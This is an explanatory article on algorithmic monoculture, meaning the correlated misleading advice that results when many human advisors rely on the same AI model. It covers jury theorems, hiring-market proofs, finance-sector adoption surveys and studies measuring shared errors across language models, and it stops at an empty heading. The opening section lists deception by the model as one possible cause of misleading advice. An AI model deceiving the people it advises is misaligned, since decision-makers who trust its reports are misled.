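# Correlated misleading advice when many human advisors rely on one underlying AI model

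## What independent advice is worth, and who now shares an AI model

Correlated misleading advice occurs when several advisors give a decision-maker the same false account at the same time because they all relied on one AI model or on models that make similar errors. An advisor is any person, team, agency or firm that gives a judgement to someone who has to make a decision. Advice is misleading when it leads a competent reader to a false belief. The cause can be an honest error, a bias the model acquired in training, or deception. The reader can seldom tell which.

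Organisations have long guarded against bad advice by asking more than one advisor the same question. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a foreign company buy the operator of its largest port. It asks the finance ministry, the transport ministry, the competition authority, the customs service and an intelligence agency whether the sale would give the buyer's home government a way to interrupt the country's trade. Each agency writes its paper without seeing the others' drafts. All five answer no, and the minister approves the sale. But staff at all five agencies drafted with the same AI model, and the model's summary of the buyer's statutes left out a clause that gives the home government a veto over port operations. The minister mistook the five answers for independent readings of the statutes when they all relied on the same incomplete summary.

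Without the shared model, the five papers would have protected the minister in two ways. People working separately tend to make different mistakes, so if the customs service misreads the statutes, the other four agencies can outvote it. Disagreement also serves as a warning, because when one paper differs from the other four, somebody is likely to ask why and may then find the missing clause. This is redundancy, in which several advisors do the same task so that one failure does not decide the outcome. If each agency is wrong one time in ten and the errors are independent, a majority of the five is wrong less than one time in a hundred. If all five repeat one source that is wrong one time in ten, the majority is also wrong one time in ten, which is no better than asking a single agency.

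Correlated errors occur together more often than they would if the advisors erred independently. They make a vote among the advisors less reliable, and they also remove the disagreement that would warn of a mistake, because five papers that agree look the same whether they are right or wrong.

Human advisors have never been fully independent either. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Picking on the Same Person* that hiring managers at different companies often agreed even without software, partly because they wanted the same things in an applicant and partly because they held the same social biases. But the managers also differed, so an applicant whom one firm turned away unfairly could still get a hearing at another. One study they cite found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. The worry is that AI models may remove much of this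 variety.

### Degrees of sharing

A model here is a program that answers written questions in writing, after a developer has trained it on a very large body of text. The developer trains it once and then runs copies for many customers. A deployment is a setting in which a customer uses the model, such as one firm's research assistant or one ministry's drafting tool. Models belong to the same model family if they share a developer, training data or a base model, which is the general-purpose model from which a developer makes more specialised ones.

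The closest form of sharing is the port case, where every agency uses the same model. The intelligence agency may attach classified files, the competition authority may tell the model to focus on market shares, and most models word their answers differently from one run to the next, so the five papers will not be identical. But the deployments share everything the model learned in training, including anything it learned wrongly.

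Suppose instead that the finance ministry pays for a developer's largest model, the customs service uses a cheaper one from the same developer, and the transport ministry has a contractor adapt a third. If the developer built all three from one base model, or trained them on the same data, a false association in that data can reach every agency's paper. Someone reading a list of the agencies' contracts might miss this, because the products are different and have different names.

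In the loosest form of sharing, different developers train their models separately but take much of the text from the same public web pages, books and code, so a mistake common in that text can appear in rival models. A minister can find out that the agencies use a single model by asking them, but purchasing records don't show overlap in training data, and developers rarely publish enough about their data for an outsider to measure it.

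### Algorithmic monoculture

Such sharing is usually called algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one pathogen. The comparison became standard in computer security, and the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale applied it to credit assessment, arguing that lenders' converging methods failed together when economic conditions changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) recount this history in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* and use the term for a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

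Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can make results worse even in ordinary years, whereas the farming comparison suggests better results in ordinary years and an occasional disaster. In their mathematical model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or use a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

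If both firms use the vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second gets the vendor's second choice. If it had made its own, equally accurate ranking, it would sometimes have disagreed with the vendor about the best applicant and hired its own first choice instead. Under a wide range of assumptions, that applicant is better on average than the vendor's second choice. The proof also assumes that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, which leaves better applicants available. When both conditions hold, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though the two together would hire better people if both used their own evaluators. The loss does not depend on any shock or unusual input.

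This result depends partly on competition, because once one firm hires an applicant, the other cannot. Five agencies that report to one minister do not compete in this way, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It still gives a reason to doubt the usual test of a new tool, because a trial that favours the model over one agency's analysts can leave open whether all five agencies should adopt it. The theorem also shows how a monoculture can form without anyone planning it, when each agency picks the most accurate tool available and they all end up with the same one.

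Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover systems that share components, whether they use the same underlying model or are rival models with overlapping training data. They also tested whether shared components lead to shared failures. Their measure divides how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen if each system's failures fell at random. If two systems each fail 10% of people, chance alone would leave 1% of people failed by both. If 3% are failed by both, the ratio is three.

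On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that users adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. When the team adapted CLIP, an image model, and RoBERTa, a text model, the ratio depended heavily on the adaptation method. Linear probing, which leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a small layer on top, consistently produced more shared failures than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself.

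An agency that types questions into a finished model changes it even less than a linear probe does. That is a modest reason to expect its errors to resemble those of other agencies that use the same model. The 2022 experiments used systems that sort inputs into categories, and models that draft policy papers may behave differently.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Finance offers usable figures on how many advisors share a model, because central banks and supervisors have begun to collect them. The European Central Bank (ECB) took up the subject in November 2026 with a paper by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and they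 depend on a concentrated group of model and cloud providers. The paper also concludes that institutions can face a common risk even when they use the technology for different tasks. This is plainly true of a data centre failure, because customers lose the service whatever they were using it for, but it is true of misleading advice only if a flaw in the model shows up across different tasks.

Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the ECB, writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" raises operational risk for public authorities as well as private firms. Adoption outside finance is still patchy, though. EconoTimes, citing the paper, reports Eurostat figures showing that about 20% of enterprises in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year.

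British finance is much further along. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), based on a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the firms' AI systems, up from 33% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Among systems that firms class as highly material, the outside share rose from 35% to 53% over the same period. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds, so the rise is only a rough guide. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that the Mills review for the FCA also warns about dependence on a few technology providers.

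Firms that buy AI from outside may not all buy from the same company. Several surveys measure concentration directly, but they count different things. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers financial firms, their technology vendors and their regulators. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), from the previous round of the British survey, includes a share for model suppliers. The benchmarking company Evident, whose figures appear in Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*, tracks AI projects at the world's 50 largest banks.

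| Group | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firms worldwide | Firms that use OpenAI's models | 76% | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| Financial regulators worldwide | Regulators that use OpenAI's models | 48% | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| UK financial firms, 2024 | Top three companies' share of reported model providers | 44% | Bank of England |
| UK financial firms, 2026 | Top three companies' share of cloud and computing relationships | 79% | DIGIT |
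| 50 largest banks | AI projects that run on OpenAI's models | One third, down from half a year earlier | Computer Weekly |

The highest figure, 79%, is the least relevant to advice. It concerns cloud companies, which rent out computers, and one cloud can host many developers' models, so the figure matters far more for outages than for shared mistakes. The figures for OpenAI can differ without conflicting, because a bank that runs only a third of its projects on OpenAI's models still counts as a user of OpenAI. Many firms buy from more than one developer. In the Cambridge Judge Business School survey, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's, which adds up to nearly two developers per firm. Evident's figures suggest that the market among the largest banks has become less concentrated over the past year.

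The figure for regulators is closest to the port case because regulators are public agencies that governments consult. If 48% of regulators use OpenAI's models and they choose independently, the chance that at least three of five randomly picked regulators use them is a little under half, and the chance that all five do is about one in forty. For five financial firms, at 76%, the chance that all five do is about one in four. These estimates assume that the survey's respondents are typical. They also group together all of a developer's customers, who may be using different models from the same family. Agencies of a single government could match more often than estimated here if they buy through a joint contract. Even so, partial overlap is more likely than all five agencies using one model, since 24% of the regulators surveyed used no foundation model at all.

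These counts miss some sharing. Authorities told the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to monitor cross-border risks, that some firms label a model they bought and modified "third-party", while others label it "internally developed" (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025). Two agencies could therefore each list an in-house system even though both systems use the same base model. Such systems are common, since 63% of the firms and 65% of the regulators surveyed by Cambridge Judge Business School run internal workflows on outside foundation models. Vendors' products can also obscure sharing. A third of the vendors in that survey used Anthropic's models, so an analyst using a specialist research product may be consulting the same model as a colleague elsewhere who has an account with the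 developer.

### The same supplier and the same question

A shared model leads advisors to make the same mistake only if they ask it the same question, or questions similar enough to produce the same error, and then use its answers in what they write. If two banks license the same model, but one uses it to write code and the other to answer complaints, a mistake it makes about foreign veto rights harms neither.

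Evidence of that kind is much scarcer. The FSB survey, in early 2025, drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities ask firms whether they use third-party models. Few collect data on market correlations linked to AI, such as signs that firms' systems lead them to act alike, and some assess that danger together with supplier concentration, so the two are easily confused. Fewer than half collect monitoring data every year, and none collects it more often. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported in October that the Board had since published 12 sound practices for institutions that adopt AI, though good practice inside one firm does not reveal what its competitors ask.

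In an August 2026 letter to the G20, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He was writing about cyberattacks, which are a different danger from shared misleading advice. Firms notice a disruption quickly, but a minister with five matching papers has no sign that anything has failed.

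The latest British survey comes somewhat closer to the question of advice because it covers how firms use AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps. DIGIT reports that 105 firms completed the full questionnaire. Of these, 80% used agents for decision support, 46% let agents act within fixed rules, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments. In British finance, then, agents mostly inform a person who then decides or advises, as in the port case. But "decision support" is a broad label, and two firms that both report it may be asking their agents about unrelated matters.

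Developers can see what customers ask more easily than supervisors can, within the limits of their privacy terms. Weistroffer's paper uses data from one developer, Anthropic, whose index of activity on its Claude.ai service shows that automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions in August 2025, up from 27% in January. These figures measure how much work people hand over, but not whether different people hand over the same question.

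The gap in the evidence matters less when someone deliberately asks for redundancy. The minister put one question to five agencies, so no survey is needed to show that they faced the same question. The minister still doesn't know how many analysts in each agency passed the question to the model, whether they worded it alike, or how much of the output survived into the final paper. A decision-maker could ask for this information along with the advice. The agencies might struggle to say much about the model itself if they are like the financial firms in the British survey. Only 24% of those firms said that they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

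## How shared errors reduce the value of many advisors

The minister who put one question to five agencies was relying on an old argument for asking more than one person. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. His jury theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Independence means that learning one voter is wrong gives no reason to expect a mistake from another. If these assumptions hold, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

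When analysts err independently, even a small group is much more accurate than one analyst. If each analyst is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time in a group of three, 5.8% in a group of five, and 1.2% in a group of eleven.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to suppose that advisors are independent if they don't talk to one another. Secret voting stops one voter from influencing another, but anything that influences several voters at once, such as a witness report, a shared method or the heat in the room, still links their errors. In the port case, the model's faulty summary reached all five agencies even though none saw another's draft.

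Holding the common cause fixed can restore the theorem's assumption of independence, but it can break the assumption that each advisor is more likely to be right than wrong. Given that the summary left out the veto clause, the customs service's remaining mistakes may well be independent of the finance ministry's. But each agency is now more likely to be wrong than right about the veto, so adding agencies only makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a basic tension in jury theorems, because the facts that must be held fixed to secure independence will almost always include some that mislead everybody.

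Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who are each more likely than not to read the shared evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct majority verdict approaches, but can't exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the model's summary misleads on 2% of questions and each agency independently misreads the summary 10% of the time. A majority of five agencies is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 2.0% of the time. Adding agencies helps correct individual misreadings, but it can't restore a clause that the summary left out.

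### The effective number of advisors

Advisors often give a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose each agency estimates how many days of trade the country would lose if the port closed. The estimates are right on average, their errors have variance s², and the errors of any two agencies have correlation r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The minister takes the average of n estimates. Its variance combines the n separate variances with the n(n − 1) terms that link one agency's error to another's, and comes to

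s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With independent errors this is s²/n, so the average keeps improving as agencies are added. The effective number of advisors is the number of independent advisors whose average would have the same variance:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For five agencies with r = 0.4, the effective number is 1.9. If a single estimate is typically off by 10 days, the average of five independent estimates is typically off by 4.5 days, and the average of these five is typically off by 7.2 days. A hundred agencies would be equivalent to 2.46 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1/r, or 2.5, because averaging can't remove the error they share.

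Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources of information with related errors are together worth only as much as a smaller number of independent sources. An error correlation (r) of 0.4 is realistic for AI models, since Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured about 0.39 among nine of them on one task.

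The formula covers only errors that have no consistent direction. If the model always underestimates the losses, the average will be too low by the same amount however many agencies contribute. The formula also uses only the correlation between pairs of advisors, which doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong at once. Suppose five agencies copy one source on 40% of yes-or-no questions, work independently on the rest, and are wrong 20% of the time in both cases. Then r is 0.4 and all five are wrong 8% of the time. If the chance of error instead varies gradually from question to question, r can still be 0.4 with all five wrong about half as often.

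### Fewer mistakes, made together

We have so far assumed that the shared source is no more accurate than the advisors it replaced. But an agency usually adopts a model because it expects fewer mistakes, and it may be right. Suppose independent analysts each err 20% of the time and a model errs 2% of the time. In the extreme case, all five agencies repeat the model's answer.

| Outcome | Five independent analysts | Five agencies repeating one model |
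|---|---|---|
| A given agency is wrong | 20% | 2% |
| The majority is wrong | 5.8% | 2% |
| All five are wrong | 0.032% | 2% |
| The five disagree | 67.2% | 0% |

The model makes a wrong majority about a third as likely, but it makes total failure about 60 times likelier.

The majority figure matters most when there are many similar cases, the majority decides each one, and the organisation can tolerate a mistake in any of them. A ministry deciding 10,000 routine import licences this way would get about 580 wrong with the independent analysts and 200 wrong with the model, so it should use the model.

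The chance that all five advisors are wrong matters more when a single dissenting paper is enough to halt a decision and start an inquiry. A minister might well adopt that rule for the sale of a port, because the sale is hard to reverse. In 10,000 such decisions, the independent analysts would all be wrong about three times, while the five agencies relying on the model would all be wrong 200 times. The chance that all five are wrong also matters more if they advise different clients whose losses are worse when they coincide, such as banks that lend to one another.

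Investigating disagreements costs money, though. The independent analysts disagree on two questions out of three, and the majority is usually right, so many inquiries would only confirm the majority view. Assuming an inquiry always finds the truth, and ignoring the cost of the analysts and the model, the independent analysts are the better choice when an undetected mistake costs more than about 34 times as much as an inquiry. Mistakes are probably that expensive for a port sale but not for an import licence.

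Agreement also means less when it comes from one source. Suppose one sale in a hundred is dangerous, and the error rates in the table hold for dangerous and safe sales alike. When five independent analysts all warn against a sale, they are right 91% of the time. When five agencies, or fifty, all repeat the model's warning, they are right 33% of the time, because the model's false alarms about the 99 safe sales outnumber its correct warnings about the dangerous one. Dietrich and List proved a general version of this for juries. If the shared evidence is unreliable enough, a unanimous verdict can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however large the jury.

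### A better ranking, worse hires

A model that errs a tenth as often as an analyst is a large improvement. When the improvement is smaller, sharing one model can make even the average result worse, as Kleinberg and Raghavan proved for two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants.

Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants. Ana is worth 2 to either firm, Ben 1 and Cem 0, but the firms have only imperfect rankings of them. The correct order is the most likely ranking, and each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. A ranking therefore has an 8 in 21 chance of being correct and a 1 in 21 chance of being exactly reversed.

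If both firms use the same ranking, they hire its top two applicants and miss Ana whenever it puts her last, which happens 14.3% of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, the second firm may still hire Ana after the first passes her over, and both firms miss her only 11.6% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two places to fill. After choosing its first hire, the committee may do better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining applicants afresh than to hire its original runner-up.

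Now a vendor offers a slightly better ranking, in which each wrongly ordered pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5. The vendor's ranking puts Ana first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own evaluators. The firms hire in random order, and the table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own evaluators | The other firm uses the vendor |
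|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The vendor | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by switching to the vendor, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each averages 1.236, less than the 1.241 it averaged before the vendor arrived. This resembles Braess's paradox in road planning, in which a new road slows everyone down because every driver takes it.

The loss here is about half of one per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another example with three applicants in which it is about 4%, and one with three firms in which the average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing a ranking does not always cause a loss. It makes no difference in the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of rankings that fills each place by a new weighted draw from the remaining applicants. With 15 applicants and one common type of random error, a firm can even do better by using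 its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

### How large the loss can be, and who gains

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan's original theorem left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) sets a limit for any number of firms and any number of rankings, some shared and some private. If each firm chooses the ranking that serves it best, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the firms could have achieved by coordinating.

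The worst case comes close to that half. Imagine one star applicant, one who is nearly as good, and many who would add nothing. One shared ranking always puts the star first and orders everyone else at random, while another puts both good applicants near the top. Each firm uses the first ranking, hoping to choose before the others and hire the star. One firm gets the star, but the second good applicant almost always goes unhired.

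The guarantee holds only if, for any two applicants, the ranking is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. If rankings can violate this condition without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Milder violations weaken the guarantee gradually. For instance, if the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the best possible total is at most five times what the firms achieve, instead of at most twice.

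In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) studied markets with many firms and found that a shared ranking causes a larger loss for the firms but a gain for many applicants. When firms evaluate separately, an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly. If extreme errors are rare enough, an applicant's best rating out of many is a very good guide to their ability, so as the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants. When the firms share one ranking, adding firms does not improve accuracy.

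Applicants gain because, under a shared ranking, anyone good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job can take it at their favourite firm. The number of jobs is fixed, so no more people go without work than before, although they are different people. The shared ranking makes some applicants more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to get nothing.

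The two results differ partly because Peng and Garg assume every firm uses the shared ranking, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues let firms choose another. Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note that fully independent evaluators are an unrealistic standard of comparison, since human evaluators share biases too. They also argue that firms have a reason to look for their own information, because they can profit by finding good applicants the shared ranking missed.

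Hedden and Raghavan's third argument is that a shared algorithm can combine many separate judgements. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their independent estimates. They did slightly worse when each relied on its own estimate, and worse again when all relied on a single estimate. But somebody has to produce the independent estimates first, which Hedden and Raghavan concede may be impractical. The minister would have to pay for five separate analyses, the expense that the shared model was supposed to save.

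### From hiring to advice on one question

The hiring theorem's central conflict, between what suits each firm and what suits the group, also arises outside hiring. Suppose the agencies' analysts err 20% of the time and a model errs 15% of the time. An agency that cares about the accuracy of its own papers should adopt the model. The first adoption also helps the minister, because it lowers the chance of a wrong majority from 5.8% to 5.0%. The second raises that chance to 8.0%, and the third raises it to 15%, since three agencies are a majority and they now make every mistake together. Each of the three agencies is more accurate than before, but the majority is about 2.6 times as likely to be wrong. The same conflict arises with any model that errs less than 20% but more than 5.8% of the time.

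The agencies don't compete for an answer as employers compete for applicants, so one source of loss disappears, but so do several of the reassurances. The limit of one half applies to the total value of people hired, so it doesn't limit the harm from selling a port to the wrong buyer. The applicants' gain has no counterpart either, because nobody is choosing among the agencies. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their defence depends on exclusive choices, and they contrast these with film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. Five agencies answering one question are more like those juries than like employers, because they can all give the same answer.

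The argument from profit is also weaker for agencies. A firm gets a good employee when it spots an overlooked applicant, but an agency that contradicts four others may get only extra work unless the minister rewards useful dissent. The condition that a source be right at least as often as it is wrong must hold for each pair of applicants, not just on average. For example, a model can be right on 98% of questions and still be consistently wrong about one country's veto laws.

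Advisors' errors can add up even when their clients are separate and don't compete. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that take advice from a shared system, where one error can lead every farm to apply too much fertiliser at once. The environmental cost in the model grows with the square of the total excess or shortfall. For example, if five farms use equal amounts of land and have the same typical error, the expected squared total is five times as large when their errors are identical as when they are independent.

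A shared system can also slow learning. Hedden and Raghavan consider people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better option. If separate groups keep their own records, at least one group is likely to stay with it, and society is more likely to find out which option is best in the long run. This result does not require exclusive choices, so it could apply to agencies that recommend one of two cargo inspection methods each year and learn from the results. It has little bearing on one-time decisions, such as a government's sale of a port.

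## How often AI models make the same mistakes

How much protection the minister loses depends on how similar the agencies' errors are. Even if the agencies share a model, their errors might vary somewhat, because each analyst words the question differently and the model's answers change from one run to the next. The errors might vary more if the agencies buy models from rival developers. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with exam-style questions, where it is easy to see whether two answers are wrong in the same way.

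### Asking one model again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety this produces. They had several models review 742 books and compared these reviews with readers' reviews on the website Goodreads, using a program that scored how positive each review was. Readers' reviews averaged above 0.95 out of 1 for 2.8% of the books, while reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so for every book. Telling the two models to write as a particular person lowered the share only to 98.9% and 97.6%. In another model, Llama-2-chat, a higher temperature helped a little, but at a very high setting about half of its reviews were incoherent.

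Less varied output can be an advantage. In the same study, models solved programming problems with a smaller range of algorithms than people did, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct. The book review results show similar writing, but they don't show whether a model repeats its mistakes, because a book review has no right answer.

Fermi questions have right answers, but they ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models 529 of these questions, about 350 times per question for each model. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied between answers. The shared part accounted for 91% of the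 variance in the median model, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%. By the formula for the effective number of advisors, the 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

A model's answers varied independently around the same wrong value. When copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of answers shrank by 93%, but the copies became hardly any more accurate because the error they shared stayed the same.

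The 91% figure partly reflects the choice of questions. Their true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, so the models missed some by enormous margins. On 15 simpler questions about how many objects fit in a container, the common part was 76%. Most of the models were much smaller than those an agency would buy. Revising the prompt (the instruction that accompanies the question) lowered the average error by about a fifth of a power of ten. Giving each copy its own prompt also helped, but the effect was too small to rule out chance.

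*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied a situation closer to five agencies using one model. In a university course, 53 students wrote their own prompts and put each assigned question to a model 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the students' records. Those consistent answers were right 52% of the time, only slightly better than the 48% for all its majority answers, so an analyst would have learned very little about whether an answer was right by rerunning the question.

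On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who asked. Usually only two or three students had the same question, and some may have shared code, so their prompts were less independent than those of separate agencies would be. Even so, different students' prompts often led to the same mistake.

### Asking models from different developers

Using different models would restore some redundancy if they failed on different questions, or gave different wrong answers to the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time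 on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models matched more often. On Helm, the estimates imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. A shared developer adds only about 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, higher accuracy adds about 5 points, less than a shared developer (about 7) or a shared architecture (about 8). An agency that replaces one leading model with a rival's may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

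Kohli's nine models, which had an error correlation of 0.39, came from seven developers. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer.

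Kohli also reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answer labels, and raised the temperature, and the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. The overlap therefore doesn't depend on one particular wording. But all nine models received the same new prompt in each test, so the results don't show what would happen if nine agencies each wrote their own.

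People did better on the same measure. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 5.8 independent votes on this task, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two others, where the models were worth about 2.4. For these estimates, Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers instead of following the same ten people throughout. The comparison also favours people because their majority answer was treated as correct, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as one.

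The correlation is higher in forecasting, but that figure is less reliable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which became 0.78 when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes were probably in the models' training data.

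This measure makes forecasters look more alike than they are, because their errors are calculated from the same outcomes. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters with no knowledge of the events guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both will be much too low when an event happens and much too high when it doesn't, so their errors correlate at 0.86 even though their forecasts are unrelated. Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research, but the comparison is fair only if that research calculated errors in the same way on similar questions. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

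*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a buyer who didn't know which model was best could easily have done worse by picking one. But if models with these accuracies had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

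In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.20.

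Each leading model made only about 32 mistakes, so the estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the estimate. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and all three models gave the better answer, all three would be marked wrong on the same questions. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36, even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for the smaller models and saw little change, but those models made many more real mistakes. Faulty keys might therefore explain part of the finding that better models are more alike.

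| Study | Models tested include | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 | Exam questions |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasts |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B | Numerical estimates |
| Ding | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 | Exam questions |
| Kohli | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Relations between sentences |
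| Manrique and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Legal questions |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better of two answers |

Shared errors appear in every generation in the table, but the tasks and measures differ too much to show whether models are becoming more alike. There seem to be no comparable measurements yet for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Policy papers are also harder to test than questions with fixed answers. In the Colombian study, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness when it had to write out its answer. Models clearly make more mistakes on written answers, but the study checked for shared mistakes only on the multiple-choice questions.

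### Why the errors are alike

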